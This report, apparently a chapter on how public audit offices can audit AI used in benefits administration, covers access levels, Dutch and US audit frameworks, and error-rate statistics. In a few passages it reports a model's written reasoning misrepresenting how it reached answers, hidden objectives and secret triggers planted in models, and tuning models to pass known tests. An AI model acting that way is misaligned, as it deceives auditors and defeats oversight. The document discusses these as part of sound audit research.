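An SAI usually has a legal right to see the agency's records, which gives it better access than a journalist has. Further along the supply chain, it may have little more access than a journalist. According to *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024), auditors who have no contract with the organisation they examine typically struggle to get the information they need. In *Auditing of AI*, Mökander (2023) expects AI auditors to depend, like safety inspectors, on the cooperation of the companies they inspect, because intellectual property rights and privacy law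 limit what auditors may see.

Some AI developers let outsiders examine non-public information, usually under individually negotiated contracts. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the developers can then substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. An SAI could hardly accept such terms, because its independence depends on choosing its own topics and publishing its findings.

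Suppliers have legitimate reasons to be cautious about giving auditors access, because a leak could expose trade secrets and criminals could misuse a stolen model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to limit the risk. Auditors can run tests on the developer's servers without being able to copy the model, or they can work on the developer's premises under a confidentiality agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends inspectors into nuclear facilities, which also hold dangerous secrets. Suppliers can therefore reasonably ask for controls on access, but secrecy is a weak reason to refuse it. Whether an auditor can insist on access depends on the law and the contract.

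### Four levels of access

| Access | Questions the auditor can answer | Questions that stay open |
|---|---|---|
| Logged results | Were past decisions correct, where the right answer is known? Did refusal rates differ between groups? | Why did a particular result come out as it did? What would happen in cases that have not yet come up? |
| Submitting test cases | How does the current version handle a payslip with back pay? Does the result change if only the claimant's name changes? | Do inputs that nobody tried cause failures? Did the developers take reasonable care? |
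| Documentation and training records | What data and instructions did the developers use? Which faults did they know about, and what did they do about them? | How does the finished system actually behave? |
| The model itself | Can specialist attacks make it fail? Does its internal activity reveal a claimant's ethnicity? Does further training bring out unwanted abilities? | What were all the reasons for a decision? Is the model free of hidden faults? What did the developers intend? |

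These levels are not strictly cumulative. An auditor with a copy of the model can also submit test cases, but may know nothing about how the developers trained it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) therefore proposes three levels, each giving the auditor deeper access to the model and fuller information about it than the last.

Auditors can sometimes find evidence of discrimination with very little access to a system. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights investigated an algorithm that the Dutch tax administration used to look for fraud in childcare allowances. According to Zaccour and colleagues, the investigators had only tables counting the algorithm's right and wrong predictions for each group. They could not see the data behind the predictions or submit cases of their own, but their analysis served in legal proceedings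 as evidence of indirect discrimination. The tables were useful evidence because indirect discrimination concerns a rule's effects on a group, and they recorded those effects.

Zaccour and colleagues also simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and the other public health insurance coverage, and degraded the data an auditor would receive. Summary tables generally stayed accurate even after the researchers added random noise to protect privacy. Individual records were less dependable, and auditors who ran the model on records missing one important piece of information could misjudge the difference between groups. An agency that cites privacy can therefore often still release useful summary tables, but removing fields from individual records may make the audit unreliable.

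*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that auditors should at minimum be able to submit test cases. It compares this to crash-testing a car, and access to the model's internal numbers to inspecting every component. Documentation cannot replace these tests, because developers can train quite different models from the same data, but it can reveal design choices that tests might miss. Around 2017, Facebook's ranking formula gave emotional "reactions" five times the weight of "likes", which unintentionally promoted emotional content. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of the training procedure might have prompted the company to justify or drop that choice.

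Casper and colleagues consider test cases alone too weak for a rigorous audit. Cen and Alur accept that such tests can miss problems, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur give more weight to cost and protecting trade secrets, while Casper and colleagues give more to finding unusual failures. Running test cases, the cheaper form of access, provides much of the evidence needed for most questions in a benefits audit.

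### Outputs that nobody can trace to reasons

In an ordinary program, an engineer can point to the line of code that averages the payslips. A large language model has no such line because it produces text through calculations on billions of numbers, none of which is labelled "back pay". An auditor who wants to know the reasons for an output can either ask the model or examine its internal activity.

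An auditor can easily ask an AI system how it reached an answer, but the system's explanation is unreliable. Fortune (2025) described experiments in which researchers at Anthropic gave Claude a hard mathematics problem with an incorrect hint and found that its written reasoning misrepresented how it had reached its answer. On an easier question, Claude's answer stated that it had run a calculation, but Josh Batson, one of the researchers, said that their techniques "reveal no evidence at all of this having occurred". *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which hints changed models' answers while the accompanying text denied that there were any hints.

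Anthropic acknowledges that there are limits to what people can learn "just by talking to an AI model". If the invented agency's log contains the sentence "income exceeds the limit", the auditor can check it against the payslips. But the sentence is poor evidence of what led to the recommendation, because the same model generated both.

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the study of a model's internal activity. Researchers look for patterns inside the model, form a hypothesis about which ones produced an output, and alter those patterns to see whether the output changes. This can give an auditor evidence about what caused an output, but the methods are not ready for routine audits. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the explanations are often incomplete, and large models take far more time and resources to analyse. Interventions are also hard to interpret, partly because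 of the "hydra effect", in which other parts of a model compensate for one that researchers have disabled. An intervention that works on one model may fail on another.

*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes an audit method that compares a model's internal features with those of a panel of reference models and picks out whatever the panel does not account for. The controlled tests used only three hidden objectives, which the researchers had planted in models from two families. The method's names for features remain hypotheses until someone tests them, and a fault shared by every model in the panel will look normal.

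Well-written reasons can also mislead an auditor. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026), an exploratory study of a small open-weight model, reports that the model can produce balanced ethical arguments while the best-scoring descriptions of its internal state are about the subject under discussion and don't mention ethics. The study did not test whether these internal features caused the model's verdicts. An auditor should at least not treat a thoughtful-sounding refusal letter as evidence that the system weighed the claimant's circumstances.

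Even if a developer cooperated fully, auditors could not yet check its AI systems completely. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits of the most advanced AI companies, the highest of which would let auditors rule out significant deception by a company. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons.

### Systems that change after testing

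In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations with Twitter users. Within 24 hours it was posting racist and antisemitic messages, and the company shut it down. A test the day before its release would have revealed little about how Tay would behave after learning from those users.

Tay is an extreme case. A benefits product is more likely to change because the supplier rewrites its instructions or installs a new model, but the effect on an audit is similar. Brundage and colleagues warn that such changes can make a sound audit conclusion partly misleading within days or weeks. They want audit findings to state the conditions under which they hold and to lapse when those conditions change, and they propose automatic monitoring between full reviews. This would be a considerable change for public auditors. The EUROSAI parallel audit took more than a year and a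 half, and a supplier could replace its model several times in that time.

An agency can reduce the problem by contract. It can require notice of changes, ask the supplier to keep old versions available, and repeat its own tests before each update. These measures cost money and work only if the supplier controls the model.

The supplier often lacks the information an auditor needs. In the invented case, a different company made the general-purpose model inside the product. The supplier can log the model's outputs and send it test cases, like any other customer, but it has never seen the training records or the model's internal numbers, so even an unlimited right to inspect the supplier would not give the auditor access to them. The maker may also update or retire the model without asking the supplier or the agency. If the version that assessed the woman's claim no longer runs anywhere, the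 auditor cannot repeat the assessment.

An outside assessment of the model maker would help with some questions. The audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and harmful social effects such as addiction. Such an audit could support the maker's claim that it protects customers' data, but it would not test how the model handles back pay under this agency's rules and the supplier's instructions.

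Auditors who cannot get access to a product sometimes examine a substitute. Birhane and colleagues mention an audit of Proctorio, an exam-supervision software company, that tested the open-source software underneath its product. Faults in a substitute are good reasons to question the supplier, but they do not prove that the product has the same faults, because the supplier may have corrected them.

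### Too few skilled auditors

An organisation with the legal right to examine an algorithm may still be unable to do it. Zaccour and colleagues note that data protection authorities may already have the power to audit algorithms, but may lack the resources and typically choose other kinds of investigation.

There is little research on the skills of AI auditors, and little of it concerns SAIs. Verma and colleagues cite interviews with 35 AI auditors suggesting that the many available tools do not adequately support holding anyone to account. They also point to a shortage of recognised training and certification.

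The shortage matters more for some questions than for others. An ordinary auditor can recalculate an income from three payslips, but comparing results between groups needs statistics. In one of the simulations by Zaccour and colleagues, more than 10 per cent of samples of 1,000 records pointed to bias against the wrong group, and an auditor who did not calculate the uncertainty could have published that as a finding. Examining a model's internal activity requires specialists whom few audit offices employ.

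More money can solve much of the shortage of experts in audit offices, but slowly, because ministries and companies compete for the same people. Audit offices can also hire outside experts, but those with the right skills may have worked for the companies under examination, or may hope to. Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and audit work. Several of these researchers belong to organisations that assess AI models, so they too would benefit from a larger market for such work.

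### The comparison with human officials

Anthropic compares its models with people and notes that even neuroscientists do not know all the details of how human brains work. Sceptics can use this comparison to argue that it seems unfair to demand more of software than of caseworkers, since governments have long audited benefits offices without examining caseworkers' brains.

Researchers have long studied people's decisions from the outside, which is a good argument against banning every system that nobody fully understands. Mökander recounts a 2004 experiment in which researchers answered job advertisements with fictitious CVs that were similar except for the applicant's name. CVs with white-sounding names were 50 per cent more likely to bring a call back, so the researchers could find discrimination without knowing what any employer was thinking.

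An AI system is in some ways easier to test than a hiring department, because an auditor can submit the same application hundreds of times and change one detail each time. Cen and Alur point out that testing the department would mean gathering its staff to judge a large set of applications, and that staff who knew about the test could hide their preferences. The AI system's results may still not match its behaviour in practice, although Cen and Alur say they are guaranteed to. Casper and colleagues warn that developers who know the test cases can adjust a model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault.

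When a claimant or a court asks for an answer, a caseworker can explain herself and answer further questions, and she can face discipline if she lied. No comparable pressure applies to a model. Placing a person between the model and the public does not necessarily help. Loi and Spielkamp describe a public servant who ranks job applicants with rating software because it looks fair and accurate to her. Nobody has told her that it is unsuitable for that post. Her account of her reasons is honest, but no reasonable applicant should be satisfied with it, and punishing her would not help. Better answers would have to come from the managers who encouraged her to use the software and failed to train her.

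An AI system also differs from caseworkers in scale. Fifty caseworkers each have their own habits, and a claimant who appeals may get a more careful caseworker. A fault in a single model can affect every similar claim in the country. The harm is greater, but the fault may also be easier to find, because it leaves a repeated pattern in the logs if the agency keeps them.

### Testing outcomes without looking inside

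For the income-tested allowance, auditors can largely test AI as they test people, by checking results and ignoring what happens inside. The law determines the correct answer, auditors can work it out themselves, and the agency can pay a claimant what it owes her. These tests also still work after a change of model, since the same payslips should give the same answer whichever company's product reads them. Research into the model's internals would add expense and might not change any conclusions.

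Rare errors are harder to find by sampling. Suppose a fault affects only 4 of the agency's 40,000 claims, all from people with an unusual kind of back pay. A random sample of 300 claims has about a 3 per cent chance of including any of them. Casper and colleagues point out that no finite number of test cases can guarantee how a system will behave without further assumptions. The auditor might still find this fault quickly by reading the supplier's instructions and noticing that they omit the rule for this kind of back pay. Documentation can therefore often reveal faults that outcome tests miss, and it is much easier to read than a model's internal activity.

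Duties to give reasons are a different kind of limit. In the European Union, people harmed by automated decisions may have a right to an explanation. How much the model's internal workings matter depends on whether the explanation has to justify the decision or identify its cause. They hardly matter if a caseworker can justify a refusal by calculating the income herself and citing the legal limit. But when a score picks out families for a fraud investigation, there may be no separate calculation to cite. Equal selection rates for different groups would not explain why one family was chosen, or show whether the ground was lawful. Casper and colleagues add that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still have undesirable biases in how it reaches its results.

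Past results also become much less useful when conditions change. If parliament changes the law to count back pay as income, thousands of correct decisions under the old law show almost nothing about how the system will apply the new one. An auditor who can submit test cases can write new ones before the law takes effect, but an auditor with access only to logs has to wait until real claimants have received wrong decisions.

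The hardest case is a fault that does not appear during tests. *Position* (2026), a position paper on the limits of behavioural testing, argues that a model that suppresses a property during an evaluation can leave the same record as a model without it. This is a remote worry for an allowance calculator but a serious one for a system that guards government networks, where an attacker may have planted a response to a secret trigger. The paper acknowledges research suggesting that audits of internal activity are becoming practical for hidden objectives, but it supports only a pilot for now. An auditor asked to confirm that such a system has no hidden behaviour can report which tests it passed, but should decline to confirm anything more.

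## How auditors test an AI system

If auditors can report only which tests a system has passed, readers need to know how the auditors chose those tests and what else they examined. Audit offices began to publish methods for such audits around 2020. Five European SAIs wrote a joint guide, and the Netherlands Court of Audit and the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) each published its own framework.

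### Three published methods

The SAIs of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom wrote their guide for audits of machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from examples instead of following a programmer's rules. The AI Standards Hub's *Auditing machine learning algorithms* (2020) dates the first version to 24 November 2020. Norway's SAI, Riksrevisjonen, reports in its *Framework for the assessment of responsible AI* that the five institutions updated the guide in 2023 and added an Excel tool.

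According to the *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* from the Bundesrechnungshof, Germany's SAI, the guide contains an audit catalogue and draws on scientific research, earlier audits of ordinary software projects and pilot audits of machine learning. *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, in the INTOSAI Journal, adds that auditors need IT audit methods because a model is normally one part of a larger computer system. The five institutions were partly preparing for the future, since Britain's National Audit Office says in *How to audit artificial intelligence models* that it was not finding many machine learning models in decision-making.

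The Dutch framework covers simple programs as well as machine learning. The Netherlands Court of Audit introduced it in *Understanding algorithms* (2021), after concluding that ministers needed to scrutinise complex automation more closely. Version 2.0 followed in 2024 (Brand, Hoffmann and Van der Merwe, *Development of effective methods and tools for the auditing of AI algorithms*, 2025). Its five areas are governance and accountability, model and data, privacy, general IT controls, and ethics. The court covers ethics by linking principles such as fairness and human autonomy to questions in the other four areas, rather than through separate questions.

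GAO published its AI Accountability Framework in June 2021, after a forum with experts from government, industry and non-profit organisations. The framework, *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), sets out key practices under four principles: governance, data, performance and monitoring. Under governance, for example, an agency should set clear goals and involve people with different interests in the system. GAO restated the principles in testimony after 2021.

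| | Five-institution guide | Dutch framework | US framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version | 2023 | 2.0 (2024) | 2021 |
| Systems covered | Machine learning | Any algorithm, including fixed rules | AI |
| Intended users | Public auditors | Auditors and government organisations | Managers and auditors |
| Structure | Audit catalogue | Five areas | Four principles |

The Dutch and American frameworks overlap on governance and data. GAO treats monitoring as a separate principle, while Dutch auditors ask about it under both governance and model. GAO has no separate principle for privacy, but the version of the Dutch framework in use in 2022 had 15 questions on it, many of them about duties under EU data protection law.

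Auditors can also combine the methods. Riksrevisjonen staff refer to both the joint guide and the Dutch questions in their own framework. They ask whether an agency assesses risks at fixed intervals, and whether its assessment covers the application, the surrounding IT, data preparation and the work processes involved.

Brand and colleagues criticise the Dutch framework for not covering the effects of AI on human rights in general. They would also separate bias and fairness from robustness and safety, which the framework groups under "model and data". The human rights gap matters more, because auditors can ask about bias under either heading. Brand and colleagues also argue that large language models need their own audit guidance. They cite a 2024 toolkit by the OECD and UNESCO, which reported that no G7 member had adopted guidelines or regulations for AI audits, so audit offices have largely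 had to devise their own methods.

### The Dutch audit of nine algorithms

The Dutch court applied its framework to nine algorithms and published the results on 18 May 2022. It started with its 2021 list of government algorithms and added others from research, the national ombudsman and press reports. From these, it chose algorithms that had a large effect on people or businesses and that it thought most likely to be used irresponsibly. It also wanted a range of policy areas and types of technology, and it excluded pilots and systems no longer in use.

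*Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), the full report by the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), warns against drawing general conclusions about the government from these nine algorithms. Only two of them were technically complex: an image recognition system for passport photographs and a learning system that predicts crime. The other seven used decision trees, searches, data matching or a simple risk model.

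| Organisation | Purpose of the algorithm | Result | Main shortcomings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving licence authority | Helps assess medical fitness to drive | Passed | |
| Fines collection agency | Matches traffic fines to addresses | Passed | |
| Inlichtingenbureau, a data exchange body | Alerts municipalities to welfare payments they should check | Passed | |
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Rates the risk of applications for Covid business support | Failed | IT controls |
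| Benefits department | Helps decide housing benefit | Failed | IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Helps assess state pension claims | Failed | IT controls |
| Police | Predicts where and when crime is likely | Failed | Bias checks, privacy assessment, IT controls |
| Migration directorate | Searches for earlier registrations of foreign nationals | Failed | Terms with supplier, bias checks, IT controls |
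| National Office for Identity Data | Checks the quality of passport photographs | Failed | Terms with supplier, privacy assessment, IT controls |

The organisations had to explain what they did to reduce each risk in the framework and provide supporting documents. The auditors rated each measure as effective, partly effective or ineffective, and then judged whether the remaining risk was low, medium or high. An ineffective measure meant high risk unless the context or another safeguard reduced it. An algorithm failed if the remaining risk was high on even one of the most important elements. At least two auditors made each assessment, the whole team compared the results, and the organisations could respond before the court finalised the assessments.

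The court relied on documents, interviews and what its staff observed during the interviews. Its description of the method does not mention running the algorithms on test cases. A pass therefore meant that the organisation had taken measures against the main risks, and the court did not measure how often the algorithm was wrong.

All six organisations that failed lacked a clear view of whether only authorised staff could use the data or change the algorithm. The court had reported this problem in government computing for years. The two organisations that had outsourced their algorithms had further problems. The contract for the passport photograph software contained no clear terms about the algorithm, so the identity office could not check whether it still worked as intended. The office also did not know which characteristics the software used.

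The Netherlands Court of Audit said in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) that software used to check photographs could lead to discrimination, but it did not report that this had happened. The government later said that the software checks only the size and position of the head and whether the eyes are level, and that an official decides whether to accept the photograph. This makes serious harm less likely. However, the software works partly from contrasts between pixels, and only a test could show whether it works equally well for all skin tones.

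### What the government corrected

Before the Algemene Rekenkamer published its report, the state secretary for digitalisation asked the ministries' information and privacy officers whether the ministries could responsibly keep using the six algorithms that had failed. Their answers gave her enough confidence to allow continued use while the organisations dealt with the shortcomings. Stopping would have had drawbacks too. The court pointed out that after the benefits department shut down a different risk model in 2020 because it did not comply with privacy law, checking applications took more staff.

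Some organisations disputed the findings. In the government's written answers to parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2022), the justice minister said the court had rated 23 of the police's measures as fully effective. The police had taken most of the others but had not recorded them well enough. They began to list further steps they could take. The migration directorate questioned why the court saw a high risk in a simple search tool, but the ministry promised an impact analysis and, where necessary, new safeguards.

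In a letter to parliament in September 2024, the Algemene Rekenkamer (2024) said it was auditing the search tool again and recalled the high remaining risk it had found in its 2022 audit. The government had responded in 2022 largely with internal assessments and plans, and the court was now checking the current state of this algorithm for itself.

### An identity check, step by step

The following audit is invented, and it goes further than the Dutch one by testing the software itself. The agency that pays the income-tested allowance lets people claim on their phones. A claimant photographs her identity card and her face, and a supplier's software gives the two pictures a similarity score. If the score is below a threshold, the software rejects her and she has to bring her card to an office. About 20,000 genuine claimants use the check each year.

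The auditors start with the scope. The software can reject a genuine claimant or accept an impostor, and a higher threshold reduces one error but increases the other. Auditors who looked only at rejections could praise software that lets almost anyone through, so the auditors decide to test both errors but concentrate on wrongful rejections. They need a description of the whole process, the software version in use and a list of the services that use it. Dutch auditors start with similar questions, including whether the algorithm learns from data and whether it gives advice or acts on its own. If the agency cannot provide a full description, the auditors can still examine the parts they know about and limit their conclusion to those.

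Next, the auditors ask for documents: the contract, the agency's requirements, its risk assessment, the results of pre-purchase tests and the data protection impact assessment, which EU law requires when processing personal data poses a high risk. If these documents are missing, the auditors can still test the software and report the missing documents as a management failure, but they cannot conclude that the agency had good reasons to buy it.

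The auditors then compare the number of people who started the check with the number of recorded results. If 20,000 started and the agency has 19,400 results, they need to find out whether the other 600 people gave up or the system lost their results. The Algemene Rekenkamer found that organisations did not always make this comparison and often took the absence of error messages as proof that everything had worked. The auditors would also like to know which photographs the supplier used to train the software. Without this information, they can measure errors but may be unable to explain, for example, why the software fails more often for older people.

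The auditors can test the software by resubmitting stored photographs to the version that originally judged them. This shows whether the software gives the same results and whether the agency's records are correct. But the agency may have deleted the photographs for privacy reasons. In the Dutch passport system, the application terminal keeps biometric data for no more than 10 days after an application is complete, although linked systems keep the photograph for 16 years.

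The auditors can also run new tests. They invite 300 people, chosen at random from everyone who started the check, confirm their identities from documents and ask them to use it. A list of successful claimants would leave out the people whom the software had rejected. To test for wrongful acceptance, the auditors have volunteers use someone else's card. If the supplier refuses the access they need, the auditors can use office records. If 90 people whom the software rejected last year later proved their identity at an office, the auditors can report at least 90 wrongful rejections, but they do not know how many others gave up.

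The average error rate can hide large differences between groups, so the auditors also calculate a rate for each group. This requires information about age, sex or skin tone that the agency may not have and sometimes cannot lawfully collect. The auditors can ask their volunteers to provide it. Otherwise, they can compare only the groups that appear in existing records, and cannot rule out worse results for other groups. Most of the Dutch organisations had not checked the effects of bias, so the court could not rule out that some of their algorithms disadvantaged particular groups.

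To examine security, the auditors check who can change the software or the threshold, whether former employees still have access, and whether a log records each change. Without this evidence, their test results are valid only for the version and settings they tested. They cannot be sure the system ran that way all year, since someone could have changed the threshold the day before they arrived.

An official's review protects a rejected claimant only if the official is willing to disagree with the software. People tend to accept a machine's output too readily, which researchers call *automation bias*. Auditors therefore examine how often officials overrule the software, how long they spend on each case and what reasons they record. With the agency's agreement, auditors can also add known wrongful rejections to the officials' normal work and count how many the officials correct. If auditors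 have only the written procedure, they can confirm that the agency requires a review, but not that the review works.

Officials in the Dutch passport system can accept a photograph against the software's advice, and the system keeps their reason for 16 years. Auditors could learn a lot from those reasons, but to detect automation bias they would also need a sample of cases where officials followed the advice.

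Finally, the auditors ask how the agency monitors the check after launch. The agency should track rejections by month, software version and type of phone, and decide in advance what change would trigger an investigation. A rise in rejections could mean more impostors or worse software, so the agency also needs to know how many rejected people later prove their identity. Without such monitoring, the auditors can report only how the check worked when they tested it.

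Some of the Dutch organisations that passed had good monitoring practices. The fines agency had a service agreement with the vehicle authority that supplies its data, and regularly monitored availability, performance and disruptions. According to the government's answers in the Tweede Kamer document, the driving licence authority periodically checks a sample of its algorithm's decisions and has found no shortcomings.

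### What 300 tests without an error can show

Suppose the software correctly accepts all 300 volunteers. The real error rate could still be above zero, because the auditors may have been lucky. If the software wrongly rejects a share *p* of genuine claimants, the chance that it accepts *n* randomly chosen claimants in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The auditors look for the error rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

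(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the software makes no errors in 300 tests, the 95 per cent upper bound on its error rate is about 0.99 per cent. Even with this perfect result, auditors could not rule out at the usual level of confidence that the software would wrongly reject up to about 199 of 20,000 claimants a year.

Suppose 30 of the 300 volunteers belong to a minority that makes up 10 per cent of claimants. With no errors in those 30 tests, the upper bound on the group's error rate is about 9.5 per cent. The results are therefore compatible with the software wrongly rejecting about 190 of the group's 2,000 members, even though they limit the overall error rate to about 1 per cent.

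If the software wrongly rejected 5 per cent of the group, or 100 people a year, it would still have about a 21 per cent chance of passing all 30 tests. The auditors would need about 300 volunteers from the group itself to bring the bound for the group down to 1 per cent. They can recruit extra members of small groups, as long as they adjust for this when they calculate the overall rate.

If the software wrongly rejects one of the 300 volunteers, the overall upper bound rises to about 1.6 per cent, or 314 people a year. All these calculations assume that the volunteers are a random sample of claimants. If mostly younger people with good phones accept the invitation, the true rate could be higher than the bound. The auditors should therefore report how many people declined and how they differed from those who took part.

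The bounds also apply only to the version that the auditors tested. Suppose the supplier installs a new model that makes fewer mistakes overall:

| Wrongful rejections a year | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Minority (2,000 people) | 10 | 60 |
| All other claimants (18,000 people) | 90 | 18 |
| Total | 100 | 78 |

The supplier can truthfully announce a 22 per cent reduction in errors, even though the software now rejects six times as many people in the minority. The auditors' earlier tests cannot reveal this, because the new model did not exist then. A new test with 30 volunteers from the minority would have about a 40 per cent chance of finding no errors, whereas one with 300 would almost certainly reveal the problem.

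Fully testing every update would be expensive. If the volunteers let the agency keep their photographs, it can run them through each new version in a few minutes and look for changes in the results. This is a useful first check, but the photographs will gradually become less typical of what claimants submit, and a supplier that has seen them could adjust its software to them. The agency therefore needs new volunteers after a major change.

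### The danger of audits on paper

Critics worry that an audit can become paperwork that makes a bad system look safe. One problem is that "algorithmic audit" has no settled meaning, according to the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*. In some laws and policies it may mean an organisation's self-assessment, and in others a rigorous independent review with access to the data, so a minister who announces that a system has "passed an audit" could mean either.

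The Dutch audit partly supports this criticism, even though it was independent. The Inlichtingenbureau passed, yet a few months later the government told parliament that it had no figures on how often the alerts sent to municipalities were correct, or what happened as a result. The court could reasonably approve how the organisation managed its algorithm, but a reader might wrongly take the pass to mean that the alerts were reliable. If the minister's account is right, the police had the opposite problem, because they lost marks mostly for not writing down good measures they had taken.

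Weak documentation can still be a serious fault. The identity office, for example, could not check its photograph software because the contract lacked the necessary terms. Records also let a later auditor check what officials say they did. The danger is that auditors check only the records. Brand and colleagues mention a scheme from the Fraunhofer institute, a German research organisation, in which a document-based assessment is only the first of three levels of assurance.

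Testing a system's actual results is the best way to prevent an agency from passing an audit on paperwork alone. An agency can quickly write an impressive bias policy, but the policy won't change how its software treats 300 volunteers from a minority in a test. Tests take more time and money than document reviews, so an office that tested every system thoroughly would examine far fewer of them. A sensible compromise is to review documents widely and test the systems that could do the most harm. Auditors should then report which systems they tested and which they judged from documents alone.

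Brand and colleagues also object to audits that take place only after a system is in use and serve mainly to punish mistakes. They want developers to use the audit framework while designing a system. This could prevent some faults, since a missing log or contract term is much easier to add before launch. Public auditors can publish their questions in advance, as the Dutch court and GAO have done, but if they helped design a particular system, they would later have to judge their own advice.

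Audit offices also need to return to the systems they have criticised. The Dutch court of audit examines three algorithms in its annual audit of the government, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). At that rate it can follow up some earlier findings, but it cannot test every software update. Agencies have to run most of those tests themselves, and the court can then repeat a few to check the results.

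## What audit offices found about the AI their governments use

Most audit offices that have looked at AI across a whole government asked which systems public bodies use, whether those bodies know if the systems work, and who is responsible for them. They relied mainly on surveys and files, and did not test any systems.

Wrong decisions in a sample are evidence of a fault, but missing test results show only that nobody can tell whether the system works, and it might work very well. When test results are missing, a minister who says the auditors found no errors is misleading the public, and so is a critic who says they proved the system defective.

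### The Dutch inventory

The childcare benefits scandal gave the Netherlands a reason to want a list of its government's algorithms. For years, the Dutch tax administration wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as benefit fraudsters and ordered many of them to repay the full allowance, sometimes over a small paperwork mistake. Families fell into debt, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

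The tax administration used a risk model to select applications for closer checks, and one factor in the model was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Software was only part of the cause, since the harsh repayment rules came from the law and the officials who applied it. But parents could not find out why the tax administration had selected them, and outsiders knew little about the model. Members of parliament pressed for a public list of the algorithms that government bodies use, and the government opened its Algorithm Register in December 2022.

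Two years later the register was still far from complete. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* summarises a 2024 investigation in which 70 government organisations reported 433 AI systems that they were using or had used. The register listed 5 per cent of them, or about 22. That figure overstates the gap, because 167 of the systems were experiments and the organisations had already ended another 141. But even if every registered system was among the 125 in regular use, the register covered fewer than a fifth of those.

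In the court's view, AI was not yet widespread in central government. It reported that 88 per cent of organisations used no more than three systems, which appears to include the 29 organisations that had none in regular use. Of the 40 organisations that used AI, 32 had three systems or fewer. The police had the most, with 23, followed by the employee insurance agency with 10. About two-thirds of the systems mainly supported internal work, such as turning speech into text or removing names from documents, and had no direct effect on the public.

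For 35 per cent of the systems in use, the organisations did not know whether the results met expectations. Some had never set goals to compare the results with. The organisations said that 82 of the 141 discontinued systems had performed as expected or better, and that they had ended them for reasons such as a lack of staff to develop them further. Good results evidently did not decide whether a system survived. All these judgements came from the organisations themselves, which may remember abandoned projects too favourably.

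The organisations also said that they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of their systems. They classified most of their systems as "minimal risk", and the court warned that they had an incentive to do so. European Union law sets additional conditions for high-risk systems, and each organisation does the first assessment of its own systems. The invented benefits agency, for example, could describe its product as a tool that reads payslips rather than one that recommends whether to pay an allowance. That would make the product sound harmless and save the agency a lot of work.

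The court did not report how many organisations had given in to this temptation. To find out, an independent reviewer would have to classify a sample of the same systems and compare the results with the organisations' own. Ewout Irrgang, the court's vice-president, called for some form of outside oversight so that parliament can be confident that the riskier systems have enough safeguards.

### What changed by 2026

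The court's annual audits of the ministries show some progress since then. The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek* (2026) on the interior ministry concludes that the minister now adequately monitors how all ministries manage their IT. He set common standards early in 2025, and his process for collecting and analysing information from the other ministries worked well that year. This matters for AI because all six algorithms that failed the court's 2022 audit had weak IT controls. The minister can still enforce improvements only in his own ministry. Checking IT controls, such as who has access to a system, also does not establish whether the system gives correct results.

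The police have made less visible progress. Their crime prediction system failed the court's 2022 audit, and in 2026 the court reported some of the same gaps in another police system, iTrechter. That system applies profiles to data from sources such as number-plate cameras. The court explained its findings in written answers that the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, published in June.

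The police had backed up their choice of profile characteristics with objective information, which reduces the risk of direct discrimination, but they had taken no measures against indirect discrimination. For example, a profile that looks for a certain type of van on a certain road at night might mostly pick out workers of one nationality. The court did not report that this had happened, but without such measures the police had little basis for ruling it out.

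The court considered the privacy risk partly under control. The police had not carried out a data protection impact assessment, but they justified the use of their profiles and had a public prosecutor review the justifications. Every profile the court examined had a clear purpose, but for about half of them the police had not explicitly explained why they needed the personal data or whether a less intrusive method would have been enough.

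MPs also asked why the police could not always give the auditors insight into iTrechter's security. The court answered that parts of the software are so old that the police cannot always demonstrate that they have applied common security principles. The obstacle to auditing here is the system's age rather than a secretive supplier or an opaque model. The police intend to replace the system.

In the same answers, the court said it had not specifically examined dependence on suppliers that year, although it regards heavy reliance on a single supplier as a risk to the availability of government systems. It had covered the subject in its cloud audit. The Dutch auditors have therefore studied both dependence and lack of verification, but mostly in separate investigations of different systems.

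### Registers and projects in New South Wales

The Australian state of New South Wales requires its agencies to assess AI projects under a common framework, so its auditors could check whether agencies had complied. The Audit Office of NSW's *Internal controls and governance 2026* (2026) examines AI at ten agencies, chosen because they used it most or stood to gain most from it.

All ten agencies had an AI register. Six recorded all their AI in it, while four recorded only the AI that they had assessed under the state's framework. An auditor or a new chief executive who relied on one of those four registers would conclude that the agency had assessed all its AI, because any tools it had failed to assess would be missing from the register.

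The auditors added that agencies need to know about AI that other companies use on their behalf and about tools that staff use without permission. Even the six fuller registers could omit these uses, as well as AI that suppliers add to existing software.

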